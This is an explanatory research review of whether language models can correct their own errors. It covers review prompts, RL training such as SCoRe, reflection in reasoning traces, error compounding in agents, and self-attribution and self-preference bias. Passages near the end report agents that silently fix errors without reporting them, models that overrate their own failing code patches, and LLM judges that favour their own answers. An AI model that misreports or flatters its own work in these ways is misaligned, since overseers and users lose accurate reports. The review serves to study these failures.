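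The 25.5-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K may also overstate how much the model corrected its errors. Its starting accuracy of 17.4% is very low for school mathematics. A Qwen 2.5 model less than half its size scored 85% in the tests by Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues. Zhang counts an answer as wrong if the scoring program can't read it, so part of the gain may come from answers that the program could read only the second time.

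Zhang also trained classifiers to decide whether a model should review its first answer, using features such as the model's confidence. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it reviewed every answer, but rose to 86.0% when the classifier chose which answers to review. The classifier was trained using correct answers, so the system did have some outside information, and Zhang describes these results as exploratory. On Corr2Cause, the classifier left Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy at 56.1%, while reviewing every answer would have raised it to 83.7%.

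### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

Li's hypothesis that strong models' errors resist correction rests on three older models and 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. In the January 2026 version of the paper, the results are as follows:

| Model | Errors | Corrected by review | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 5 (16.7%) | 6–35% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 45 (26.8%) | 20–34% |
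| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 43 (29.1%) | 22–37% |

DeepSeek had the highest accuracy, 94%, and the lowest correction rate. But three more corrections would have raised its rate to GPT-3.5's, and the intervals overlap so widely that the difference may be due to chance.

Li counted a correction when a wrong solution became right after the model checked it. Li used the answer key to select only wrong solutions for this step, so the results don't show how often checking would make a right solution wrong, or whether it would have raised any of these models' accuracy. The error-detection figures have the same problem. GPT-3.5 called 81.5% of its wrong solutions incorrect, but Li didn't show it any right ones, and a model that calls every solution incorrect would score 100%. Up to three rounds of reflection corrected 67.9% of GPT-3.5's errors and 60.8% of Claude's. Those figures are the best rates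 reached over the rounds, and an agent without the answer key wouldn't know which round to stop at.

To explain the pattern, Li sorted the errors into calculation slips, faulty logic and misread problems. Slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. Slips are plausibly easier to fix, since a model can redo a multiplication without rethinking the problem, but this is only a reasonable guess without correction rates for each type of error. The models also labelled their own errors, and only 37% of Claude's were slips, yet it corrected slightly more than GPT-3.5 did.

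### Which tasks gain from review?

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, compared tasks directly, using five models that were fairly recent in June 2026. Their clearest case is SAT, a puzzle in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. One clause might require that A is true or B is false. Finding a setting that satisfies hundreds of clauses can be very hard, but checking a proposed setting only requires going through the clauses in turn. At the other extreme were multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which require expert knowledge.

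Stav and colleagues give each kind of change as a share of all questions. Their figures convert to these correction rates (c) and corruption rates (γ):

| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT c | SAT γ | HLE accuracy | HLE c | HLE γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6% to 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 9.5% to 12.5% | 10% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% to 82.9% | 58% | under 1% | 16.5% to 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
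| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% to 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 11.0% to 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% to 92.7% | 68% | under 1% | 13.5% to 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% to 100% | 100% | 0% | 34.2% to 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE. The percentages would fit 234 SAT problems and 200 HLE questions for the other four models.)

On SAT, the models corrected at least half of their errors and almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. They had no answer key or tools, so this is the strongest evidence that intrinsic self-correction can work. It also runs against Li's pattern, because the models with higher starting accuracy mostly corrected a larger share of their errors. Stav and colleagues didn't test voting among separate answers, so there is no comparison of the two methods at equal compute.

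Accuracy on HLE also rose, even though four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. Those four gained only because they started with so few right answers. If each question had between five and ten options, random guessing would score 10% to 20%, about where those four models began. A reviewer that changed their answers at random would therefore lower their accuracy little and might even raise it.

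BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, falls between these extremes. Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how much reasoning each task needed and how easy its answers were to verify. The rank correlation with the average gain from review was 0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for the amount of reasoning. On film recommendation, which scored low on both, review either made no difference or made results worse. In the word game Codenames, where a clue can be good or bad but not simply wrong, review improved the results of four models but worsened those of Claude Haiku 4.5, which replaced its clue in about 99% of turns.

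Self-review doesn't always improve answers, though, even when they are easy to check. Kamoi and colleagues cite the Game of 24, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression that turns four given numbers into 24, as a task that is easy to verify. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested one round of Self-Refine on it. GPT-4o rose from 17.3% to 33.7% and o3-mini stayed at 86.7%, but DeepSeek-R1 fell from 84.7% to 52.0%. Those percentages are consistent with a set of 98 puzzles, on which DeepSeek-R1 changed 37 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 5 wrong ones. In the same experiment, a checklist-based review method took o3-mini from 86.7% to zero. Arithmetic errors alone could hardly explain a score of zero, so changes in answer format may also have contributed to DeepSeek-R1's loss.

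Wan and colleagues' own method did better. The model writes an abstract description of the task, including its variables and constraints, then solves the task again. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score on Game of 24 from 38.8% to 87.8%. The description is mainly about the task and less about errors in the draft, so a developer could ask for something like it before the first answer. By Kamoi and colleagues' standard, the gain may therefore come more from posing the problem better than from finding mistakes.

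Arithmetic falls in the middle. A model can recompute each step, which may be why Zhang's models did better with review on GSM8K than on BoolQ, but recomputing won't reveal that it misread the question. Review helps least when a wrong answer looks as plausible as the right one and the model can check it only against the knowledge that produced it. The CommonsenseQA losses fit this pattern, as do many of the right answers that models abandoned on HLE. These studies tested only models released before the second half of 2026, so the rates for the newest models could be quite different.

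## Do models trained to reason at length correct themselves better?

Most of the experiments so far prompted models to correct themselves, but developers can also train models to do it. Reasoning models, for example, learn in training to write out long working, and often to go back over it, before they answer. At least three of the four models in Zhang's study that had high correction rates and low corruption rates are reasoning models, though they may have made some of their corrections by simply solving the problem again.

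### Teaching a model to revise

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems, a scoring rule rewards the good attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make such attempts more likely. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used an RL method called SCoRe to teach Google's Gemini models to revise their answers. An answer key scored the attempts during training, but the model had no key when tested, so this was still intrinsic self-correction. In one example, the model had to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. It correctly reached 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying, got 24, and correctly answered 3.

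A simpler approach is to collect good revisions and train the model to imitate them. Kumar and colleagues tried two versions. STaR keeps the cases in which the model itself turned a wrong answer into a right one, while Pair-SFT matches wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. They also ran each version with added examples in which both answers were right. For Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 problems from MATH, their figures convert to these rates:

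| Training | Accuracy before and after review | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% to 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% to 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% to 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% to 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% to 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% to 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

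Training with STaR made the model change right answers to wrong ones more often, probably because every training example ended in a changed answer. Adding examples in which both the first and second answers were right reduced this, but also made the model less likely to fix errors. With Pair-SFT, it stopped fixing them altogether.

One problem is that the training examples contain the original model's mistakes, and training changes which mistakes a model makes. A model trained with Pair-SFT got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's answers but worse at correcting its own. Imitation also leads to what Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse, in which the model gives its best answer first and then makes few or no edits.

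RL removes the mismatch, because the model always practises on its current mistakes, but it doesn't prevent the collapse. When the researchers rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved together and the gap between them didn't grow. A model can earn full reward on the training problems by correcting a wrong first answer, or by getting the first answer right and repeating it, and the reward doesn't favour either strategy. SCoRe therefore has two stages:

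1. The model earns a reward for a right second answer and pays a penalty if its first answers drift away from the original model's. Its first answers stay about as bad as before, so it has to revise them to earn more.
2. The model earns rewards for both answers, plus a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. Fixing an error earns α, spoiling a right answer costs α, and anything else leaves the bonus at zero.

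On MATH, review lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the SCoRe-trained model's by 4.4, and the paper's headline gain of 15.6 points is the difference between the two. Of that gain, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones, though the trained model also had fewer wrong answers to fix. The gain is still valuable, because if each model kept fixing and spoiling answers at the same rates, review would raise the trained model's accuracy from any starting point below about 86%, compared with 24% for the original model.

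Correction itself improved more in programming. Gemini 1.0 Pro fixed 32% of its failing HumanEval programs after SCoRe training, up from 17%. If the test had its usual 164 problems, that is 25 repaired programs instead of 13, and such small counts leave the exact size of the gain uncertain.

Kumar and colleagues also compared SCoRe with voting, a comparison Kamoi and colleagues had asked such studies to make. Voting among 32 solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Writing 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. Kumar and colleagues trained and tested only one round of revision, so later rounds may help less.

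In one control experiment, they used RL to train a model only on its first answer. Its first answers were 61.8% accurate, the highest of any version, but review still lowered accuracy to 59.4%. So rewarding right answers doesn't automatically teach a model to revise. Developers reward reasoning models in much the same way, although these models can revise in their working before they give the answer that is rewarded.

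Rewarding revision can also make first answers worse. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026), a paper on video question answering, starts from the same formula for accuracy after review. If the two rates stay fixed, each extra point of first-answer accuracy adds only 1 − c − γ points to final accuracy, or 0.83 points with SCoRe's rates on MATH. So the better a model is at fixing errors, the less it gains from being right the first time. If only improvement between the two answers is rewarded, a right first answer lowers the expected reward, since it leaves nothing to improve. Giving separate credit to each stage, as SCoRe does, removes this incentive, but according to the paper, first answers can still get worse because the same weights produce both answers.

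### What models do after reaching an answer

In a long reasoning trace, a model often reaches an answer and then keeps working. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what the extra work achieves. They collected 3,427 traces on mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, read the traces and marked every line that stated an answer. To do this, it only had to recognise what quantity the question asked for, not solve the problem. People checked 426 of these marks and agreed with 94% of them. The paper counts everything up to the first marked answer as solving the problem, and each stretch from one marked answer to the next as a reflection.

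Over 90% of the reflections were confirmatory: they kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. Reflections that corrected a wrong answer usually made up less than 2%. Reflection accounted for 17% to 48% of the text the models generated and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure makes reflection look less useful than it was, because most reflections followed answers that were already correct. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right on its first answer, reflects six times on every problem, and fixes four of the 20 wrong answers. Fewer than 1% of its 600 reflections correct anything, even though the model fixes 20% of its wrong answers.

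Another of Kang and colleagues' experiments suggests that a rate of about that size is realistic. They stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector spotted an answer in its working, and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The work after the first answer had therefore been removing about a fifth of the errors, although some of the loss may come from the detector stopping the model too early. On MATH-500, the easiest of the five tests, early stopping halved the length of the traces but raised the error rate from 2.6% to 5.6%.

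The method also misses anything a model corrects before it first states an answer. *FoE* (2026) examined reflection inside first solutions and classified 67.1% of it as true correction. Another 32.4% was fake correction, in which the model changed the wording but kept the same faulty logic. But reflection corrected only a very small part of the errors in the traces, and it became rarer and shallower in later solutions.

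Models can keep reasoning after they have the right answer. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, traced some of this to a conflict with the model's first guess. They made models answer each question 64 times without any working and compared these guesses with the reasoned answer. Where the two differed more, the reasoning traces were at least 21% longer. But the guesses were usually poor. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 got 3.3% right by guessing and 76.7% by reasoning, so a conflict with its guess was little reason to doubt the reasoned answer.

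Dang and colleagues then deleted the question from the context of a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, once it had reached its first answer. The model wrote 31% to 53% less text after that answer, with little or no loss of accuracy. It had evidently been starting much of this reflection without any sign of a mistake in its reasoning.

### Has training made reflection more corrective?

Kang and colleagues found that training on traces with more reflection improves accuracy, mostly by making the first answer better. They fine-tuned two small models on traces cut off after one to six answers, keeping the total amount of text equal. Models trained on traces with six answers scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on traces with one, and 3.75 of those points came from the first answer. The researchers suggest that longer traces show a model more ways to approach a problem.

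In the same study, raising the share of training traces that contained a successful correction from none to all did not steadily improve self-correction. The chance that a model would follow a wrong answer with a right one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no upward trend. This agrees with the SCoRe experiments, in which training models to imitate corrections did little to teach them to correct themselves. RL on final answers didn't improve self-correction much either. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points from better first answers and 0.1 from reflection, and a 32-billion-parameter model gained 4.6 and 0.3.

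Some newer methods reward the reflections themselves. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own critiques, keeping only those that the answer key confirmed. They then applied RL, with a language model scoring how truthful, specific and constructive the reflections were. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score rose from 55.6% to 63.1%, and its "effective reflection ratio" rose from 0.26 to 0.50.

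That ratio is the share of all reflection keywords that appear in responses with a right final answer, not a correction rate. It rises when a model gets more problems right, even if it gets them right immediately, and when wrong responses contain fewer of these keywords. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that the average wrong response had about 3.6 times as many keywords as the average right one before training, and 1.7 times as many afterwards. The model clearly improved, but it may not have become better at correcting errors.

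*REIN* (2026) reports counts for a model trained both to reflect and to abstain. The model fixed 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and turned 22 of 2,454 right ones wrong (0.9%). Like SCoRe on MATH, it corrected a modest share of wrong answers and corrupted very few right ones. The counts cover only the trained model, so they don't show how much training changed either rate.

Other researchers are trying to reduce reflection. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) aims to suppress excessive checking. In its analysis, GPT-5 classified about 40% to 58% of reflective steps as rechecks of earlier results, and the share was larger on easier problems. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) uses RL to penalise needless reflection. In the two models it examined, accuracy was lower when traces contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm". Harder problems could cause both more reflection and more errors, so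 this doesn't prove that reflection led to the errors.

The strongest evidence that training can raise the correction rate therefore still comes from SCoRe, which used older models that didn't reason at length. The 2026 results show more accurate models and careful reviewers, but none include correction rates from before and after training.

### Do models repeat the same kind of mistake?

Mathematics problems usually have one right answer. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models the more open task of writing four new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made of trick questions. In a well-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A valid new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one,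 and it couldn't copy a question already in the test.

Three language models judged the questions, and any one of them could reject a question. The model that had written a rejected question explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself advice and tried again. Across 64 sessions, the share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Because the judges identified the failures, this isn't intrinsic self-correction.

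The gain varied with the task. In half the sessions, models had to invent questions, and 13% of retries succeeded compared with 17% of first attempts. These retries look like new attempts that gained nothing from the earlier rejection, although they also came disproportionately from sessions that had gone badly. In the other half, models had to find existing trick questions from outside the test, and 44% of retries succeeded compared with 29% of first attempts. Here the models seemed to benefit from knowing what the judges had rejected. But written advice wasn't clearly necessary, because asking for a replacement without advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice.

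In 85.4% of failed retries, the model failed in the same way as it had the first time. Because a few kinds of failure were very common, 74.7% would have matched even if the failed retries had followed the overall mix of failures at random. The models did tend to repeat their failures, but only about 11 percentage points more often than chance. These figures are also uncertain because the judges agreed only moderately with human markers.

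In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads, reasoning that it was widely shared but not part of the test. The riddle is in the test, but on the retry the model gave the same justification and chose it again.

Weatherhead and colleagues report that reflection raised pass rates by 0.036 for reasoning models and 0.111 for other models. However, averaging their results for individual models gives a gain of about 0.22 for both groups. Neither calculation shows an advantage for reasoning models.

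### How errors compound over a long task

An agent's task can take hundreds of steps, each building on the one before. If every step succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing t steps without an error is pᵗ. Setting this equal to a target success rate s gives the number of steps the agent can complete at that rate:

H = ln s / ln p

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this result in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in step accuracy can make much longer tasks possible.

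The formula assumes that p stays constant during the task and that the agent never repairs an error. It is the earlier formula for repeated review with the correction rate set to zero. Even occasional repair would make a big difference when errors are reversible. An agent with 99% step accuracy that never repairs errors has a 37% chance of still being on track after 100 steps, and that chance keeps falling. If it also had a 5% chance at each step of repairing an outstanding error, it would be on track about 83% of the time in the long run.

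Sinha and colleagues tested whether p stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words, and asked them to keep a running total as words arrived. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without any working, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

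The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers compared each new total with the model's own previous total, so a turn counted as correct if the model added correctly to a wrong total. To find out why accuracy fell, they replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so the length of the context explained part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones. They suggest this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a history full of errors, another error is more likely.

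Larger models stayed accurate over more turns but were no better at handling errors. With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy also dropped when the history contained mistakes. Removing old turns from the context helped one Gemma model, since it needs only the latest total to continue. This wouldn't suit a task that depends on much earlier information.

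Turning on reasoning mode made the biggest difference. With it on, Qwen3 models kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Writing out steps doesn't explain this by itself, because Gemma models that did so still made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones (self-conditioning). RL training may have made the Qwen3 models less likely to continue a pattern. But the software also removed their old reasoning from the context, which it didn't do for the Gemma models, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

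Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in records of agents failing three more realistic tests. They judged that about 48% of failures on ALFWorld, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 20% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, looked like self-conditioning. These estimates are rough, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it.

### When one wrong value persists

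*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) studied a simpler task, keeping a running count. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, counted a series of records and made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one of the model's earlier lines so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it.

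This differs from self-conditioning. The model added 1 correctly each time, and the original error persisted because every later count built on it. The instructions told the model to carry the count forward, so continuing from the previous line was reasonable, but it had no other way to check that line.

In another 20 runs, Serval put the true count in front of every later message, and the model returned to it within one or two steps each time. When irrelevant text before each message disrupted the count, it went wrong in 15 of 20 runs without reminders, in 19 with neutral text of the same length as the reminder, and in none with the true count. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs in which one was possible, eight recovered for at least five steps, and four of those later went wrong again. The samples are too small to say how often a reminder is needed,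 and Serval didn't test reasoning mode.

### Resisting errors without correcting them

Reasoning models can ignore a history full of mistakes, yet most of their visible reflection changes nothing. These two findings come from different situations. In the running-sum task, the model no longer had its old reasoning and started new working on every turn. Sinha and colleagues noticed that this working didn't refer back to earlier answers. If that explains the result, the models resisted their old errors by disregarding them, which doesn't require finding out what was wrong. In Kang and colleagues' traces, a model re-examined an answer with all the working that had produced it still in the context.

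In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues combined reasoning with self-checking by telling models to check their previous total on every turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. Gemma models that wrote out their steps did better at first, but the checks filled their context windows and accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 models with thinking turned on barely improved. They often failed at the check, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while recalculating.

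## Why do models miss errors in their own work that they catch in work presented as someone else's?

A model may leave its own error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't check. Tsui (2025) separated these cases in *Self-Correction Bench* by giving models the same error once in a user's message and once in the model's own reply. A model that corrects the error in the user's message has the knowledge to correct it in its own reply.

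In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the wrong answer is 3. When the user's message contained both, the model replied that 3 was incorrect and gave 2. In the other version, Tsui started the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and let the model continue, but it ended its turn without adding anything.

### How large is the blind spot?

Tsui calls this failure the self-correction blind spot and measures it with two accuracies. P(user) is the share of trials in which the model reaches the right final answer when the error is in the user's message, and P(model) is the share when the same error is in its own reply. The blind-spot rate is:

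B = 1 − P(model) / P(user)

If a model recovers from 90 of 100 errors in users' messages but from only 30 of the same errors in its own replies, its rate is 1 − 30/90, or 67%. A rate of 0 means the position made no difference, and a negative rate means the model corrected more errors in its own replies. Tsui sets the rate to 0 if the model never recovers from errors in users' messages. A model that recovers from 9 of the 100 errors in users' messages and 3 in its own replies also has a rate of 67%, although it corrects very few errors in either position.

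Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average rate was 64.5%. The test had three parts: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics solutions in which GPT-4.1 had planted errors, and 448 solutions with errors that language models had really made. The average accuracies were:

| Test | Error in user's message | Error in own reply | Own reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
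| Planted mathematics errors | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Real mathematics errors | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Some larger commercial models had the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, recovered from 99.7% of the trivial errors in users' messages but from 42.7% of those in its own replies.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. So the models often had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it.

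The success of "Wait" also points to a weakness in the comparison. The model has to respond to a wrong answer in a user's message, but it can stop after a finished answer in its own turn, as it did with 1 + 1. After "Wait", stopping is no longer natural. Tsui acknowledges that the design changes the role and the turn together, so it can't show which one matters. Some of the blind spot may therefore come from models that would find the error if they checked but never start checking.

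Models find their own errors much harder to fix than planted ones. Tsui collected wrong answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and showed each model its own errors in a user's message, as if they were someone else's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this share as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, and warns that the 64.5% figure doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in real use. Many of the planted errors were ones the models would never have made, whereas a model's real errors come from questions it finds hard.

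### Moving a wrong claim between roles

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a wrong statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in an agent's "thought", the part of its turn that holds its intermediate working. They let the agent continue for two turns and kept only the tasks on which it left the error uncorrected. Then, to give every model a reason to check, they told it to audit its reasoning and name any wrong result before answering.

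In the comparison conditions, they also gave the agent an exact copy of the statement in a user message, a calculator's response or a memory block in a system message. The original stayed in the thought each time. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each, and a language model judged whether the agent had explicitly identified the statement as wrong. These are some of the results:

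| Model and task | Thought only | Copy in user message | Copy in tool response | Copy in memory block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic puzzles | 0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 76.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

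In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one kind of copy produced a significant increase, and the largest increase in each of those 10 ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine of the 10 remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. One of the two combinations without a significant increase involved the reasoning model gpt-oss-20B, because it already flagged most of the errors without a copy.

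But the agents didn't get more answers right. Chen and colleagues checked the final answers of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B on the arithmetic problems. With the memory copy, Qwen flagged the error in 70.0% of trials, up from 16.7%, but its final accuracy rose only from 76.7% to 80.0%. Llama's flagging rose from 0% to 86.7%, while its final accuracy fell from 70.0% to 56.7%. None of the changes in final accuracy was statistically significant. Even without a copy, the agents had usually recalculated the value correctly and used it without mentioning the wrong one. Their main failure was not reporting the error, which matters if a person relies on the agent to report its mistakes or if a later step might reuse the wrong value.

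When Chen and colleagues put the second copy inside Qwen's thought, flagging rose by only 6.7 points, compared with 53.3 for the memory block, so repetition doesn't explain the increase. The role label doesn't fully explain it either, because plain brackets around the copy, with no role, raised flagging to 33.3%. Flagging reached 30.0% with a nonsense tag on a system message, 63.3% with the tag "retrieved" and 70.0% with "memory". So the system role raised flagging no more than a visible boundary did unless the tag suggested stored information.

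Chen and colleagues propose that the agents lacked "addressability", the ability to treat a claim in their own thought as a separate thing they can name and reject. A copy in a memory block lets the agent write that the memory is wrong. A general warning that earlier thoughts might contain errors doesn't identify any particular claim, and it lowered Qwen's flagging to 3.3%. This explanation fits the results, but the scoring also favours it, because an agent gets credit only if it mentions the wrong claim. All the copied claims were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would reject a correct claim in the same position. Relabelling also can't find errors by itself, because someone has to know which claim to copy.

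In a further test, the role did affect final answers. Chen and colleagues took arithmetic problems that Qwen had solved correctly and gave Qwen a wrong claim. Its final answer adopted the claim 83.3% of the time when the claim was in the thought, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. The 83.3% rate is hard to reconcile with Qwen's 76.7% accuracy in the main experiment, where the error was also in the thought, though the two tests used different problems. When the claim was in a memory block, adoption rose from 3.3% to 70% if an instruction told Qwen to trust the block without verifying it.

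### Rating a patch in the conversation that produced it

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge complete pieces of work. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. In the code-correctness test, models wrote patches, or changes to a program, for real software problems from the SWE-bench collection. They then rated how likely each patch was to be correct on a ten-point scale. The projects' own tests determined which patches worked.

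The models rated their patches in three positions. In the baseline, the patch was in a user's message in a new conversation. In the same-turn version, the model wrote the patch and rated it in one reply. In the previous-turn version, the patch was in the model's previous message, and the user then asked for a rating.

Khullar and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

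| Where the model rated its own patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | About 1 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | About 11 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | About 8 |

If a model added two points to every rating, the order and the AUROC would stay the same. The drop shows that failing patches gained more than working ones, as Khullar and colleagues' plot of ratings for GPT-5's code shows directly. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same three positions, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tested a reviewer only on other models' code would therefore miss the problem.

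A score of 0.99 is very high for judging code without running it, so many of the failing patches probably had obvious faults. The size of the bias could be quite different for subtle faults. Khullar and colleagues also didn't test long sessions in which an agent makes many changes before reviewing its work.

### Does it matter if the prompt names the author?

In a related test on insecure patches, Khullar and colleagues showed the patch in a new conversation and changed only whether the prompt attributed it to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. Each model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Ratings changed much more when the patch was in the model's own earlier turn.

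The experiments don't establish why position had the larger effect. One plausible reason is that a sentence about authorship only adds a claim to the prompt, whereas an assistant message gives the model a conversation to continue. Models train on conversations in which each assistant turn follows from the one before, so they may be unlikely to follow a turn by harshly criticizing it. The patch itself must also matter, because the bias was often much weaker when the earlier turn contained another model's work.

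Stated authorship does matter in some tasks. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model that could see its earlier answer changed it less often than it should have. This bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model of similar size. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports that authorship labels can bias a model's judgement in either direction. Khullar and colleagues' result may therefore apply only to rating a complete patch in a new conversation.

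Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could use when it rated the security of its own code, and found that more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. In Tsui's tests, by contrast, reasoning models had small or even negative blind spots. After errors in its own reply, Qwen3-14B averaged 11.7% accuracy with thinking turned off, 86.8% with "Wait" added and 84.3% with thinking turned on. Reasoning may help mainly by making a model start to check, which would help less when the model has been asked for a rating and is already checking.

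### Do models prefer their own text when they judge?

Developers often use language models as judges that score or rank answers. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over those of other models. It differs from self-attribution bias, in which a model rates the same text differently depending on where the text appears.

Self-preference is difficult to measure because a judge's own answer may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures the bias as the difference between the judge's score for its own response and a "gold" judgement that represents the response's actual quality. However, a judge that overrates its own answers may also overrate everyone else's answers to hard questions.

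*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how a judge treats its own wrong answers with how it treats wrong answers from a similarly capable model. If a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a right one 40% of the time, and prefers the other model's wrong answer 36% of the time, only the four-point difference would count as self-preference. The correction can be large. *Self- and Other-Labels* cites an estimate by Roytburg and colleagues that about 90% of measured self-preference comes from the judge's uncertainty on harder questions.

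Researchers disagree about what causes the rest. One proposal is that judges favour text that is familiar to them, as their own output usually is. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is lower when a text is less surprising to the model. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this proposal on the quarter of texts with the lowest perplexity for each judge. The self-preference ratio, where 1 means no preference, was still 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on health questions. On programming, it was 1.88 for outputs the judges recognised as their own. Recognition therefore looks more important than familiarity, at least for code. The ratio also rose with the length of the output, perhaps because longer answers are harder to judge.

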